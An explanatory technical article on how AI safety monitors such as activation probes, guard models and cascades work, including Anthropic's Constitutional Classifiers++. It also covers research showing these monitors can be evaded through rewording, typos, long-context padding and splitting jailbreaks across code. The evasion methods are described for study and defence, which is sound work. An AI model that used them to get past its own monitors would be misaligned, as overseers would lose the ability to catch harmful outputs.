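# What a safety monitor depends on inside a language model, and whether it reads the features the model uses

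## Safety monitors and what it means for one to depend on a component

A safety monitor is a system that scores a language model's inputs, outputs or internal activity for signs of harm. Companies that offer language models to the public run monitors because training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not work reliably. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts worded so that the model answers a request it would normally refuse. When a monitor's score passes a threshold, the company can block the answer, hand the request to a weaker model or send the conversation to a human reviewer.

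Developers usually describe monitors by their accuracy, which doesn't show what their verdicts depend on. A monitor that catches nearly every dangerous chemistry question may respond to the intent behind the question, or to chemical vocabulary that happened to be common in its harmful training examples. It may use the same internal signals that lead the language model to refuse, or signals that play no part in the refusal. Researchers try to find out by removing or altering parts of a model and measuring what changes.

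### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has 80. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, so the vector at "lock" in "pick the lock" can carry information about "pick". The MLP works on each token separately and computes new information from what is already in its vector.

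Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running sum at a token is the residual stream. At token $j$, after layer $L$, it equals

$$x_j^{(L)} = x_j^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{h} a_j^{(\ell,h)} + m_j^{(\ell)}\Big),$$

where $x_j^{(0)}$ is the token's starting vector, $a_j^{(\ell,h)}$ the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $m_j^{(\ell)}$ the output of that layer's MLP. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks its next token from those scores, appends it to the text and starts again.

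An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer and token, and in a large model it is several thousand numbers long. A direction is a vector in the same space. A feature is a direction that responds to an identifiable property of the input, such as being in French. The units of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, are also called features. A component is anything one can remove or replace, such as a layer, a head, an MLP, a single neuron, or a feature.

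### Guards, probes and cascades

A guard is a separate language model that labels text as safe or unsafe. The model whose traffic it scores is the watched model. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built guards in both of the usual ways to spot conversations that could have serious real-world consequences. To make a fine-tuned guard, they replaced a model's final matrix with a linear classifier and trained the whole network on labelled examples. To make a prompted guard, they gave an unmodified model the text and two possible continuations, one calling it high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to them. Both kinds of guard use only the text and process it with their own layers, which is expensive. A guard as capable as the watched model could double the cost of serving a request,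 according to Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

A probe is a small classifier that takes the watched model's activations as its input. The simplest is linear. It has one weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$, and its score at a token is

$$s_j = w \cdot x_j + b.$$

The score measures how far the activation extends along the direction $w$. Because the residual stream is a sum, the score is too, and every head and MLP up to that layer contributes a term. A conversation has many tokens, so the probe needs a rule for combining their scores, such as the mean, the maximum or a learned weighted average. Some monitors fall between guards and probes because they reuse some of the watched model's layers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested one such monitor, a fine-tuned final layer, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation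 Re-use*.

Probes need almost no extra computation because the watched model has to compute its activations anyway. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the watched model has 46 layers and activations 4,096 numbers wide. A probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a guard with four billion parameters needs about eight billion. But probes are somewhat less accurate. McKenzie and colleagues put their probe on layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B and set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless conversations. The best probe then caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best guard caught 55%. The probes caught far more at looser thresholds, where a monitor may flag 20% to 40% of harmless traffic, so they are better suited to filtering than to final judgement.

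Some designers therefore use a cascade, in which a probe scores everything and a guard sees only a selection. The method of selection determines which verdicts depend on the probe. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used two thresholds. The probe's verdict is "harmless" below the lower threshold and "harmful" above the upper one, and the guard decides the cases in between. Passing about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either monitor had alone, though with wide error bars. McKenzie and colleagues sent the guard the conversations closest to the probe's median score and averaged the two results. Anthropic's design lets the probe judge an exchange harmless on its own, but not harmful.

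### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's system takes its name from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what its Claude models may and may not help with, mainly concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates synthetic conversations from these rules and trains classifiers on them. The first generation used separate classifiers for prompts and answers, and attackers exploited this separation. They split a question across several functions in a block of code so that no single piece looked harmful, or told the model to call reagents "food flavorings" so that the answer looked harmless without the prompt. Scoring each answer together with its prompt made both tricks harder, but increased the computation the safeguards required by half. The new system, which Anthropic published in January 2026, uses a probe to offset that increase.

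While Claude writes an answer, a linear probe scores the exchange token by token. Cunningham and colleagues trained the research version on the concatenated activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. During training, they averaged the probe's scores over a window of 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not make it label a whole conversation harmful, and weighted the loss towards the tokens with the highest harm scores. The probe that used all the layers missed about 1.4% of a stored set of jailbreaks, and every smaller selection of layers did worse. The paper does not state which layers the production probe uses.

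If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a guard fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The system then combines the two raw scores, or logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a final score above zero, and the probe gives +2. If the guard gives −3, the final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25 and the answer goes through. If the guard gives −2, the final score is 1.10 − 0.90 = +0.20 and the system blocks it. So the probe's score still affects the decision after the system calls the guard, and it has slightly more influence than the guard's score if the two sets of scores spread about equally widely.

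Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025, scoring real conversations alongside the live safeguards. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the guard, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. Its compute overhead was one fortieth that of the single guard for whole exchanges, and one eighth that of a cascade with a small guard in place of the probe. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the overhead at roughly 1% if the system were applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

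The saving in compute is the best-supported of these results. Anthropic compares the flag rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for the original system, but Cunningham and colleagues also measured 0.073% for a re-implementation of the original design and 0.036% for the cascade without a probe. The probe therefore greatly reduced the compute the system used but did not by itself lower the flag rate. The evidence on robustness is also thin. In about 198,000 attempts, paid attackers found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They had found five in 569,000 attempts against the cascade without a probe. At that rate, the expected number in 198,000 attempts is 1.7, so finding one is very weak evidence that the two systems differ in robustness.

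Anthropic has since changed the safeguards around the classifiers and, in part, the classifiers themselves. It added probes against hacking misuse when it released Claude Opus 4.6, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities, but raises cybersecurity risks*. Since Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a flag can trigger a switch to a less capable model instead of a refusal. Fable 5's system card describes cybersecurity classifiers that make it fall back to Opus 4.8. In August the company rewrote the rules for biology and retrained the classifier on them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in the company's own tests, and the remaining ones go to Opus 5. Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1 in September. The August announcement describes the classifiers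 as "smaller, automated AI systems" and does not mention a probe, so it is unclear how much of the January architecture is still used for biology.

Since June, Anthropic has run another monitor alongside the classifiers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic appends a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, and Claude replies with a safety assessment of the conversation. On Fable 5, these assessments flag 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Anthropic uses them for offline review, and they do not block anything (Business Today, *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*). Because the monitor and the model it watches are the same network, whatever impairs the model's understanding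 of a conversation may also impair the assessment.

### Decodable, relied on, causally used

A probe's accuracy in picking out harmful requests does not by itself show that the model has recognised the harm, or that it acts on that recognition. Anthropic's plain-language account of its probe comes close to drawing both conclusions when it describes activation patterns that reflect something like "this seems harmful" and compares them to gut intuitions. The probe's accuracy, the model's recognition of harm and its use of that recognition each need separate evidence.

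Information is decodable at a layer if some classifier can recover it from the activations there. A monitor relies on the information if changing it, with everything else held fixed, changes the monitor's score. The monitored model causally uses the information if changing it changes the behaviour being studied, such as whether the model refuses.

Suppose a model receives the request "How do I pick the lock on my neighbours' back door while they are away?" and its activation at layer 20 has only three coordinates. The first measures lock-picking vocabulary and equals 4, the second measures whether the building belongs to someone else and equals 3, and the third measures whether the occupants are out and equals 2. A probe subtracts 2 from the vocabulary coordinate and flags the request if the result is above zero. The model refuses whenever the ownership coordinate exceeds 1. The probe's score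 is +2, so it flags the request, and the model refuses it, so the monitor and the model appear to agree.

Setting one coordinate at a time to zero shows which information the monitor relied on and which the model used. Without the vocabulary coordinate, the probe's score falls to −2 and the flag disappears, but the model still refuses, so only the monitor relied on that information. Removing the ownership coordinate leaves the score at +2, but the model now explains how to pick the lock, which means that only the model used it. Occupancy was decodable, since a classifier trained on its coordinate could accurately report whether anyone was at home, but neither the monitor nor the model used it, because removing that coordinate changes neither the score nor the response.

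A guard can rely on information, or the watched model can use it, even if a researcher fails to decode it at a particular layer with a particular classifier. A guard may rely on an unusual spelling that the watched model's layer-20 activations no longer preserve. The watched model may compute who owns the house only at layer 40, or may store the answer in a form that a linear classifier misses. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives an example of the latter. On a task about agreement between tokens, probes with quadratic terms beat linear ones by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points of AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

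Lee and Kondor also offer an exact way to state what a probe cannot register. For a set $V$ of linear probes on the same activations, the probe-invisible subspace is

$$K(V) = \bigcap_{\ell \in V} \ker \ell,$$

the set of all directions along which every probe in $V$ gives zero. Moving an activation along such a direction leaves every score as it was. A single linear probe on activations 4,096 numbers wide has an invisible subspace of 4,095 dimensions. The model may use any number of them, and a high detection rate for the probe is no evidence either way.

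### What removing a component can change

The same reasoning applies to whole components. We can remove one, run the same request again, and compare the monitor's score and the model's behaviour with the originals. The score, the behaviour, both or neither may change.

| | Model's behaviour changes | Model's behaviour stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor's score changes** | Shared: both depend on the component | Monitor-only: the verdict depends on something that the model does not need for this behaviour |
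| **Monitor's score stays the same** | Model-only: the behaviour depends on something that the monitor does not register | Neither: the removal leaves both unchanged |

In the lock example, the vocabulary coordinate is monitor-only, the ownership coordinate is model-only, and the occupancy coordinate is "neither". A shared component could be an early-layer MLP that recognises the phrase "pick the lock" and feeds both the vocabulary and the ownership coordinates. Removing it would lower the probe's score and might also end the refusal, but the probe and the model would still be using different features that have a common source. A shared component is therefore weaker evidence than a shared feature that the monitor reads what the model uses. A component's place in the table also depends on which behaviour is measured, since a head that doesn't affect whether the model refuses may well affect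 what it writes when it answers.

Some entries follow from the architecture, without an experiment. A probe that takes its input from layer 20 cannot depend on anything the model computes after layer 20, because those contributions are not yet in the sum. The model's answer can still depend on them, so every head and MLP above layer 20 must be either model-only or neither. McKenzie and colleagues' probe takes its input from layer 31 of Llama's 80 layers, so it cannot depend on the roughly 50 layers after it. If the computation that determines whether the model complies happens in those layers, the probe's score cannot reflect it.

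This holds only for a fixed text. When a probe scores an answer as the model writes it, the later layers help choose each token, which the model then reads as new input. Removing a head in layer 60 can therefore change a layer-20 score by changing the words. To separate this from a direct effect on the score, an experimenter has to feed the model the same tokens with and without the component. Even for a fixed text, components in any layer can affect the score of an all-layer probe like the one in the Constitutional Classifiers++ research. No component of the watched model can affect a guard's score for a fixed text, so an experimenter has to look inside the guard itself for the components its score depends on.

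### False alarms, shared misses and maintenance

Monitor-only dependence can easily cause false alarms. "How do I pick the lock on my own shed? I have lost the key" would score as high on vocabulary as the burglar's question, so the toy probe would flag it even though the model is right to answer. Real training data can lead to the same mistake. When McKenzie and colleagues first asked GPT-4o for examples of high- and low-stakes conversations, it signalled the stakes with particular words, and they had to filter out examples that a simple classifier could label from word counts. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their guards did.

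A false alarm alone rarely reveals its cause. In June 2026, a writer for Understanding AI found that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade (*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*). The classifier may have relied on biological vocabulary. But Anthropic had also deliberately drawn the boundary wide enough to include requests that were almost certainly benign, and a wide boundary produces the same symptom in a monitor that relies on the right things. The two causes need different remedies. Raising the threshold narrows the boundary, but it lets more harmful requests through along with the harmless ones. A monitor that relies on vocabulary needs training examples of harmless requests that use biological terms and harmful requests that don't.

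For missed attacks, the concern is that the monitor and the model may depend on the same features. Suppose one jailbreak in twenty gets past the model's own refusals, and one in twenty gets past the monitor. If the two failures are independent, one in 400 gets past both. If both rely on the same feature and the jailbreak works by suppressing it, the figure can be as high as one in twenty, in which case the monitor adds nothing. Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output. That may be true on average, but it protects the monitor only against attacks that leave intact the features its probe uses. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and a guard rank jailbreak attempts less similarly than two guards do. This is encouraging for combining a probe with a guard, but it doesn't show whether the probe fails on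 the same attempts as the model.

A probe also needs maintenance, because its weights refer to the coordinates of one particular model, and those coordinates are partly arbitrary. Lee and Kondor proved that two models with identical output scores can have different final-layer activations, related by an invertible linear map plus a shift, provided the activations and the final matrices meet certain conditions. Suppose a probe has weights (1, 0) and the activation is (3, 1), so the score is 3. If an update swaps the two coordinates, and the final matrix changes to match, the model behaves exactly as before. But the activation is now (1, 3), and the old probe's score drops to 1. Weights of (0, 1) would restore the score to 3. Real updates change behaviour as well as coordinates, and most probes take their input from middle layers, which the theorem does not cover. An engineer can therefore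 seldom calculate the correction, and normally has to retrain and retest the probe.

A guard avoids this problem because it works from text, but either kind of monitor can fail when the inputs users send change. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed to generalise to long ones, and that training on long prompts to get similar results took more than ten times the resources. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where a probe would run was enough to improve it.

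## Finding which wording, format and length move the monitor's score

The easiest way to find out what a monitor relies on is to edit its input. A tester changes one property of a request, such as its layout, keeps the rest fixed and records how much the score changes. An outside auditor can do this without access to weights or activations, as long as the monitor returns scores. Verdicts alone are much less informative, because an edit can lower a score from +3 to +0.5, most of the way to a threshold of 0, without changing the verdict.

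### Separating format from content

A matched pair is two inputs that differ in only one property. A tester can keep the intent and change the format, keep the format and make the content harmless, or keep the text and add typing errors or padding. Combining two properties, with two versions of each, takes only four inputs and shows how much each property contributes to the score. The table below shows the burglar's request from the lock example and a harmless request, each written as a direct question and as a chatty message. The scores are invented, and the monitor flags anything above zero.

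| | Harmful content | Harmless content |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct question** | "How do I pick the lock on my neighbours' back door while they are away?" **+3.0** | "How do I water the plants on my neighbours' back porch while they are away?" **+1.0** |
| **Chatty message** | "hey, neighbours are away, want to get in their back door. any way to pick the lock?" **−0.5** | "hey, neighbours are away, want to save their porch plants. any way to water them?" **−1.5** |

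The effect of format is the difference between the rows, averaged over the two columns. The effect of content is the difference between the columns, averaged over the two rows:

$$\text{format} = \tfrac12\big[(3.0+0.5) + (1.0+1.5)\big] = 3.0, \qquad \text{content} = \tfrac12\big[(3.0-1.0) + (-0.5+1.5)\big] = 1.5.$$

Format and content together account for the whole gap of 4.5 between the burglar's direct question and the chatty message about plants, and format accounts for two-thirds of it. The monitor flags the direct question about plants and misses the burglar's chatty message. A developer who tested it only on direct harmful questions and chatty harmless messages would find no errors. Changing the threshold can't fix both errors, because the harmless question scores higher than the harmful message. Content moves the score by 2.0 in direct questions but only by 1.0 in chatty messages,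 so the monitor is less sensitive to harm in casual writing.

One odd word could account for the scores in a single set of four, so a tester needs many sets and should look at the spread as well as the average. The same arithmetic works for any other property, including how explicitly a request names the harm, which may also affect whether the model refuses.

Without disguised harmless prompts in the test, a tester cannot distinguish a monitor that recognises disguised harm from one that flags disguises. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that a probe flagged 35% of reworded harmless prompts and Llama Guard 3, a guard from Meta, flagged 37%, while the watched models themselves refused only 4.5%. The paper also tested Latent Guard, a detector that works from activations, on matched sets of disguised harmful and disguised harmless prompts.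 For every model, the share of harmful prompts it missed and the share of harmless prompts it flagged added up to nearly 1. This means that it flagged harmful and harmless prompts at nearly the same rate, so its verdict at that threshold contains almost no information about harm.

### Checking that only one property changed

Rewriting a prompt usually changes more than the tester intended. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows how to check for this, using probes for a different property. The probes are meant to detect whether a prompt comes from a test of the model or from an ordinary user. Researchers had trained such probes on benchmark questions and chat messages, which differ in layout as well as purpose. Devbunova added the two missing combinations of layout and purpose. To produce user messages in a test format, the AI model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote real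 ones as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. For test prompts in a casual format, Devbunova used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark.

The chat messages originally had a median length of 113 characters, against 248 for the benchmark questions, so Devbunova sampled them to match the benchmark's distribution of lengths. Some of the rewrites also contained answers that DeepSeek-V3 had supplied without being asked. The probe classed 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests with those answers left in, and 94% to 95% after they were removed. As a last control, DeepSeek-V3 put the user messages into an academic tone without changing their layout. The probe classed almost none of these as tests, which showed that it was responding to the template and not to formal language.

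The probe trained in the usual way classed 98.8% of benchmark questions and 94.5% of the rewritten user messages as tests, and none of the casual prompts of either kind. By the arithmetic above, format accounts for about 97 percentage points and purpose for about 2. Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of format and purpose, and format accounted for about 3 points and purpose for about 96. This second result is less certain because all the casual test prompts, in both training and evaluation, came from one dataset, which the new probe may partly have learned to recognise.

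Statistical correction is a poor substitute for data on the missing combinations of label and format. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, with one benchmark for each type. The probes reached 100% accuracy, but this fell to 33.5%, which is chance, after the researchers used regression to remove whatever was predictable from the benchmark's identity, the number of answer options and the length of the response. They concluded that the probes had detected only task format. However, because each reasoning type had its own benchmark, the correction would also have removed any difference between reasoning types that the probes could have used.

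The experiment shows that 100% accuracy was not evidence of separate reasoning types, but it can't show that the model lacks them. Removing a benchmark's identity amounts to subtracting that benchmark's average activation from each of its examples. Because each benchmark stood for a single type of reasoning, this also removed any average difference between the types, so a linear probe would have fallen to about chance whether or not the model had separate types.

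### Harmful phrasing with harmless content

Harm probes are prone to the same confusion because their harmful and harmless training examples often come from different datasets. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on the last-layer activation at the final token of each prompt, using Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Each classifier learned to separate one collection of harmful requests, such as AdvBench, from one collection of ordinary instructions. The classifiers were 98.6% to 100% accurate on unseen examples from the same collections.

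The researchers then had GPT-4o "clean" the harmful requests. It replaced each dangerous term with a harmless one that looked or sounded similar, and kept the grammar and the number of words. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct label for cleaned requests is "harmless", but the probes flagged 63% to 92% of them as harmful, which is an accuracy of 8% to 37%. A table caption in the paper can mislead because it describes the probes as highly accurate on cleaned text. The numbers in the table and the follow-up experiment make sense only if "harmless" is the right answer.

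In the follow-up, Wang and colleagues tested for what they call instructional patterns, the phrasing and structure typical of the harmful collections. They had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned requests while keeping their harmless meaning. The Llama probe's accuracy on AdvBench requests rose from 20.6% to 96.0%, and accuracy across all models and the two collections tested rose to between 82.7% and 100%.

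This shows that phrasing strongly affects the verdict when the content is harmless. But GPT-4o did not paraphrase the harmful originals, so the experiment did not test how phrasing affects the verdict on harmful content. A probe that labelled every unfamiliar phrasing harmless would have produced the same recovery. That is a real possibility, because in another of the paper's tests, probes trained on one harmful collection caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in AdvBench or HarmBench, which they had not seen.

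The other cue Wang and colleagues identify is trigger words. The probes gave false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases also separated the original collections with 84% to 100% accuracy, so a probe could do well on them without learning anything deeper.

The size of the drop on cleaned text should be treated with some caution, because the instructions to GPT-4o offered "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money", and a probe might flag nonsense for reasons unrelated to harmful phrasing. When the researchers asked the models directly, they labelled 96.5% to 100% of the original requests correctly, which suggests that the models contained information the probes weren't using. However, that comparison did not include the cleaned requests.

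A later paper, *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), tried to use that ability by adding an instruction to classify the input before a probe reads the activations. This makes the probe transfer better to new datasets. The probe still transferred better when the labels were an uninformative A and B and the instruction contained no attack vocabulary, so trigger words in the instruction do not explain the gain. However, the added instruction is itself an instructional pattern, and the paper does not claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

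### Typing errors

Typing errors make a good test because they change the text but normally leave the request the same. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe on about 168,000 prompts from 29 datasets, using the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the final token of the user's message. They then made about three small edits near the end of each message, such as hitting a neighbouring key or typing a full stop for a question mark. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, the share of malicious prompts that the probe caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. AUROC, which averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates, fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so a developer who looked only at AUROC would have missed the drop.

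The researchers measured how far a typo turns the activation vector. For "What is the capital of Crance?" the angle at the final token was 44°, although the model still answered "Paris". Two entirely different prompts were on average only 35° apart. If the activation keeps its length $R$ and turns by an angle $\theta$, a linear probe's score can change by at most

$$|\Delta s| \le \|w\| \cdot 2R\sin(\theta/2).$$

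At 44° the limit is 0.75 times $\|w\|R$. But the effect of a typo fades quickly. Ten tokens later the angle was typically about 5°, which lowers the limit to 0.08 times $\|w\|R$. A probe that uses only the final token is therefore most vulnerable to typos in the last few words.

Probes that combine many tokens should be less affected by these errors. David and colleagues tested this with the small set of edits near the end and with a typo in every second word. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of malicious prompts caught. MultiMax, a design from Kramár and colleagues, has several scoring heads and takes the highest-scoring token for each.

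| How the probe combines tokens | A few errors near the end | A typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Final token only | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Small neural network on each token, then the mean | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Learned weighted average (attention) | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Highest token per head (MultiMax) | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Averaging protects against a few errors in one place but may do badly when errors are everywhere. The numbers in the right-hand column are also harder to interpret, because heavy misspelling changes the model's behaviour as well as the probe's score. Only the lighter edits are a clean test of the probe. To check that the edits had preserved the meaning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare the watched models' responses to the original and misspelt prompts. It judged that the models had understood the same request in 94.6%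 of 594 pairs. With a few errors near the end, the responses themselves were equivalent in 82% to 96% of cases, depending on the model and the type of prompt, but with a typo in every second word, only 50% to 76% were. One model refused a question about breaking into the Pentagon but partly answered the misspelt version.

Training the final-token probe on misspelt text raised its catch rate on the edited messages from 85.4% to 93.8%. Another repair worked better. Because the disturbance from typos fades over later tokens, the researchers appended a fixed text of about 30 tokens to the user's message and retrained the probe to work from the end of it. They then discarded the added text so that it did not change the model's answer. The new probe caught 99.3% of malicious prompts without typos and 98.7% of those with them. Typos were a smaller problem than unfamiliar data. When David and colleagues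 left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the original probe on it, accuracy averaged 77.5% even without added typos, compared with above 99% on familiar data.

### Longer contexts

Padding a request with irrelevant text is also a matched edit, because it doesn't change what the request asks. Kramár and colleagues tested this for Gemini by padding requests for cyberattack help with whole code repositories. They put the request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository, and built harmless prompts in a similar way, with an average length of more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that was trained on short prompts and averaged its scores over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones.

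This happens because averaging over a long prompt dilutes the attack's score. Suppose an attack contains 50 tokens that score +4, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. The mean is +0.25 in a 200-token prompt, just enough for a flag, but −0.9997 in a 900,000-token prompt, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no attack.

Learned weights delay this problem but do not remove it. An attention probe gives token $j$ a weight proportional to $e^{a_j}$, where $a_j$ is a learned relevance score, and the weights add up to 1. If $a_j$ is 5 points higher for the harmful tokens, each of them counts as much as 148 ordinary ones. The harmful tokens then receive 98% of the weight in the short prompt, which gives a final score of +3.9, but 0.8% in the long one, where the score drops to −0.96. Kramár and colleagues' attention probe missed 10.0% of short attacks and 87.9% of long ones. It also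 flagged none of the long harmless prompts, so it undertriggered on long contexts, although they say at one point in their paper that such probes overtrigger on them.

Using only the highest token score prevents dilution but makes false alarms more likely on longer texts, which have more chances to contain an odd token. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a 200-token prompt would raise a false alarm 0.02% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. Real tokens are not independent, but the results showed the same pattern. One version of MultiMax with 20 heads caught 100% of the long attacks, after rounding, but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

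As a compromise, the researchers chose a probe that computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these averages. In the example, some windows consist entirely of harmful tokens and score +4 however long the prompt is, while a single odd token has to outweigh its neighbours to cause a false alarm. This probe missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, although its training data contained no long prompts. An ordinary attention probe trained on long prompts had rates of 1.3% and 1.2%, but training it took 22 times as much compute.

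The new design made the probe robust to changes in length but hardly more robust to changes in wording. Kramár and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each short attack as part of a story. A rewrite can easily lose the harmful intent, so they counted an attack only if the response to it was at least as harmful as the response that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. The selected probe missed 42.5% of these attacks, compared with 43.4% for the ordinary attention probe.

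### From the input to the network

Matched inputs show which properties of a text a monitor responds to, but not where in the network the response arises. The four scores in the lock example could come from a probe whose weights point partly along a direction for question format. They could equally come from a watched model that represents the burglary less strongly when the message is chatty, and then even a probe with ideal weights would produce the same pattern. Retraining the probe could correct its weights, but it could not restore information missing from the activations.

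The typo results are similarly ambiguous, because a misspelling can change both how the text divides into tokens and what the attention heads pass on to later positions. David and colleagues controlled for the change in tokens when they measured the rotation of activations, but not when they measured the probe's drop from 97.4% to 85.4%, so either effect or both may have caused that drop. Separating the two requires examining the activations at each layer and token.

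## Locating the signal by probing layers and token positions

Engineers usually locate the signal with a layer sweep. They run labelled harmful and harmless prompts through the watched model, save the activations after every layer at several token positions, and train the same kind of simple classifier on each combination of layer and position. The classifiers' performance on new prompts shows where the label can be decoded. Suppose the monitor that missed the burglar's chatty message is a probe at layer 20. If a new probe at layer 25 can tell that message from the chatty one about plants, moving the monitor to layer 25 should help. If probes fail at every layer, the watched model may not represent the burglary clearly enough in casual writing for any linear probe to detect it.

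Token position matters because an activation can carry information only about its own token and the ones before it. In "How do I pick the lock on my neighbours' back door while they are away?", the activation at "lock" cannot reflect whose door it is. Engineers therefore usually try the last token of the user's message, the last token before the answer begins, and an average over the whole message.

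A poor choice of token positions can make information look absent at every layer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes on the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 writes before it answers multiple-choice questions, to predict which option it would pick. The best linear probe was right 31.85% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. An attention probe reached 87.98%. The paper attributes this gap to the model not keeping its current answer available at every token, so a classifier has to find the tokens where the answer changes. The choice mattered less for high-stakes conversations. McKenzie and colleagues found that probes on the last token did consistently poorly, but a plain average over tokens came close to an attention probe.

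### Two simple probes

Most sweeps use logistic regression. If $z$ is the activation at the chosen layer and position, it turns the linear score $s = w \cdot z + b$ into a probability of harm, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. With labels $y_i = 1$ for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, training finds the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big] + \frac{1}{2C}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

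A harmful prompt with a score of +2 adds 0.13 to the first term, and one with a score of −2 adds 2.13, so confident errors add the most. The second term, the regularisation, penalises large weights. This penalty is strong when $C$ is small, weakens as $C$ grows, and disappears when $C$ is infinite.

The mean-difference probe needs no such setting. Its direction runs from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, and its threshold lies halfway between them:

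$$w = \bar z_{\text{harmful}} - \bar z_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad b = -\tfrac12\, w\cdot(\bar z_{\text{harmful}} + \bar z_{\text{harmless}}).$$

If the harmful prompts in the lock example average (4, 3, 2) on vocabulary, ownership and occupancy, and the harmless prompts average (1, 2, 2), then $w$ = (3, 1, 0) and $b$ = −10. The burglar's request, at (4, 3, 2), scores 12 + 3 − 10 = +5. A question about the lock on one's own shed, at (4, 0, 2), scores 12 − 10 = +2, which is a false alarm. The probe depends mostly on vocabulary because vocabulary differed most between the two sets of training prompts.

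Logistic regression often classifies somewhat better than a mean-difference probe because it also accounts for how the coordinates vary together. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of probe for telling true statements from false ones. Logistic regression and support vector machines, both linear methods, were the most accurate. The mean-difference probe did reasonably well, and a small neural network did worse than the best linear probes. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers.

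### Splitting the data and choosing the layer

It is best to plot both AUROC and recall at 1% false positives for each probe, because a probe can have a high AUROC and still have low recall. McKenzie and colleagues' probe had an average AUROC of 0.916 but a recall of only 43%. Measuring recall at 1% false positives takes many harmless examples. One of their test sets, of conversations between doctors and patients, has 86 examples, 43 of them low-stakes. One per cent of 43 is less than one conversation, so the threshold has to lie above every low-stakes score, and a single odd conversation can determine the result.

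The test prompts also have to be independent of the training prompts. To build their training data, McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o invent pairs of situations, such as a chemical plant polluting the sea and a school composting project, then write messages for each situation in various tones, lengths and languages. If an engineer split such data at random, an angry French message about the chemical plant could land in the training set and a polite English one in the test set. The probe could then classify the second message correctly by recognising the plant. A grouped split prevents this by keeping everything derived from one situation in the same set. Each matched set of four in the lock example also has to be kept together.

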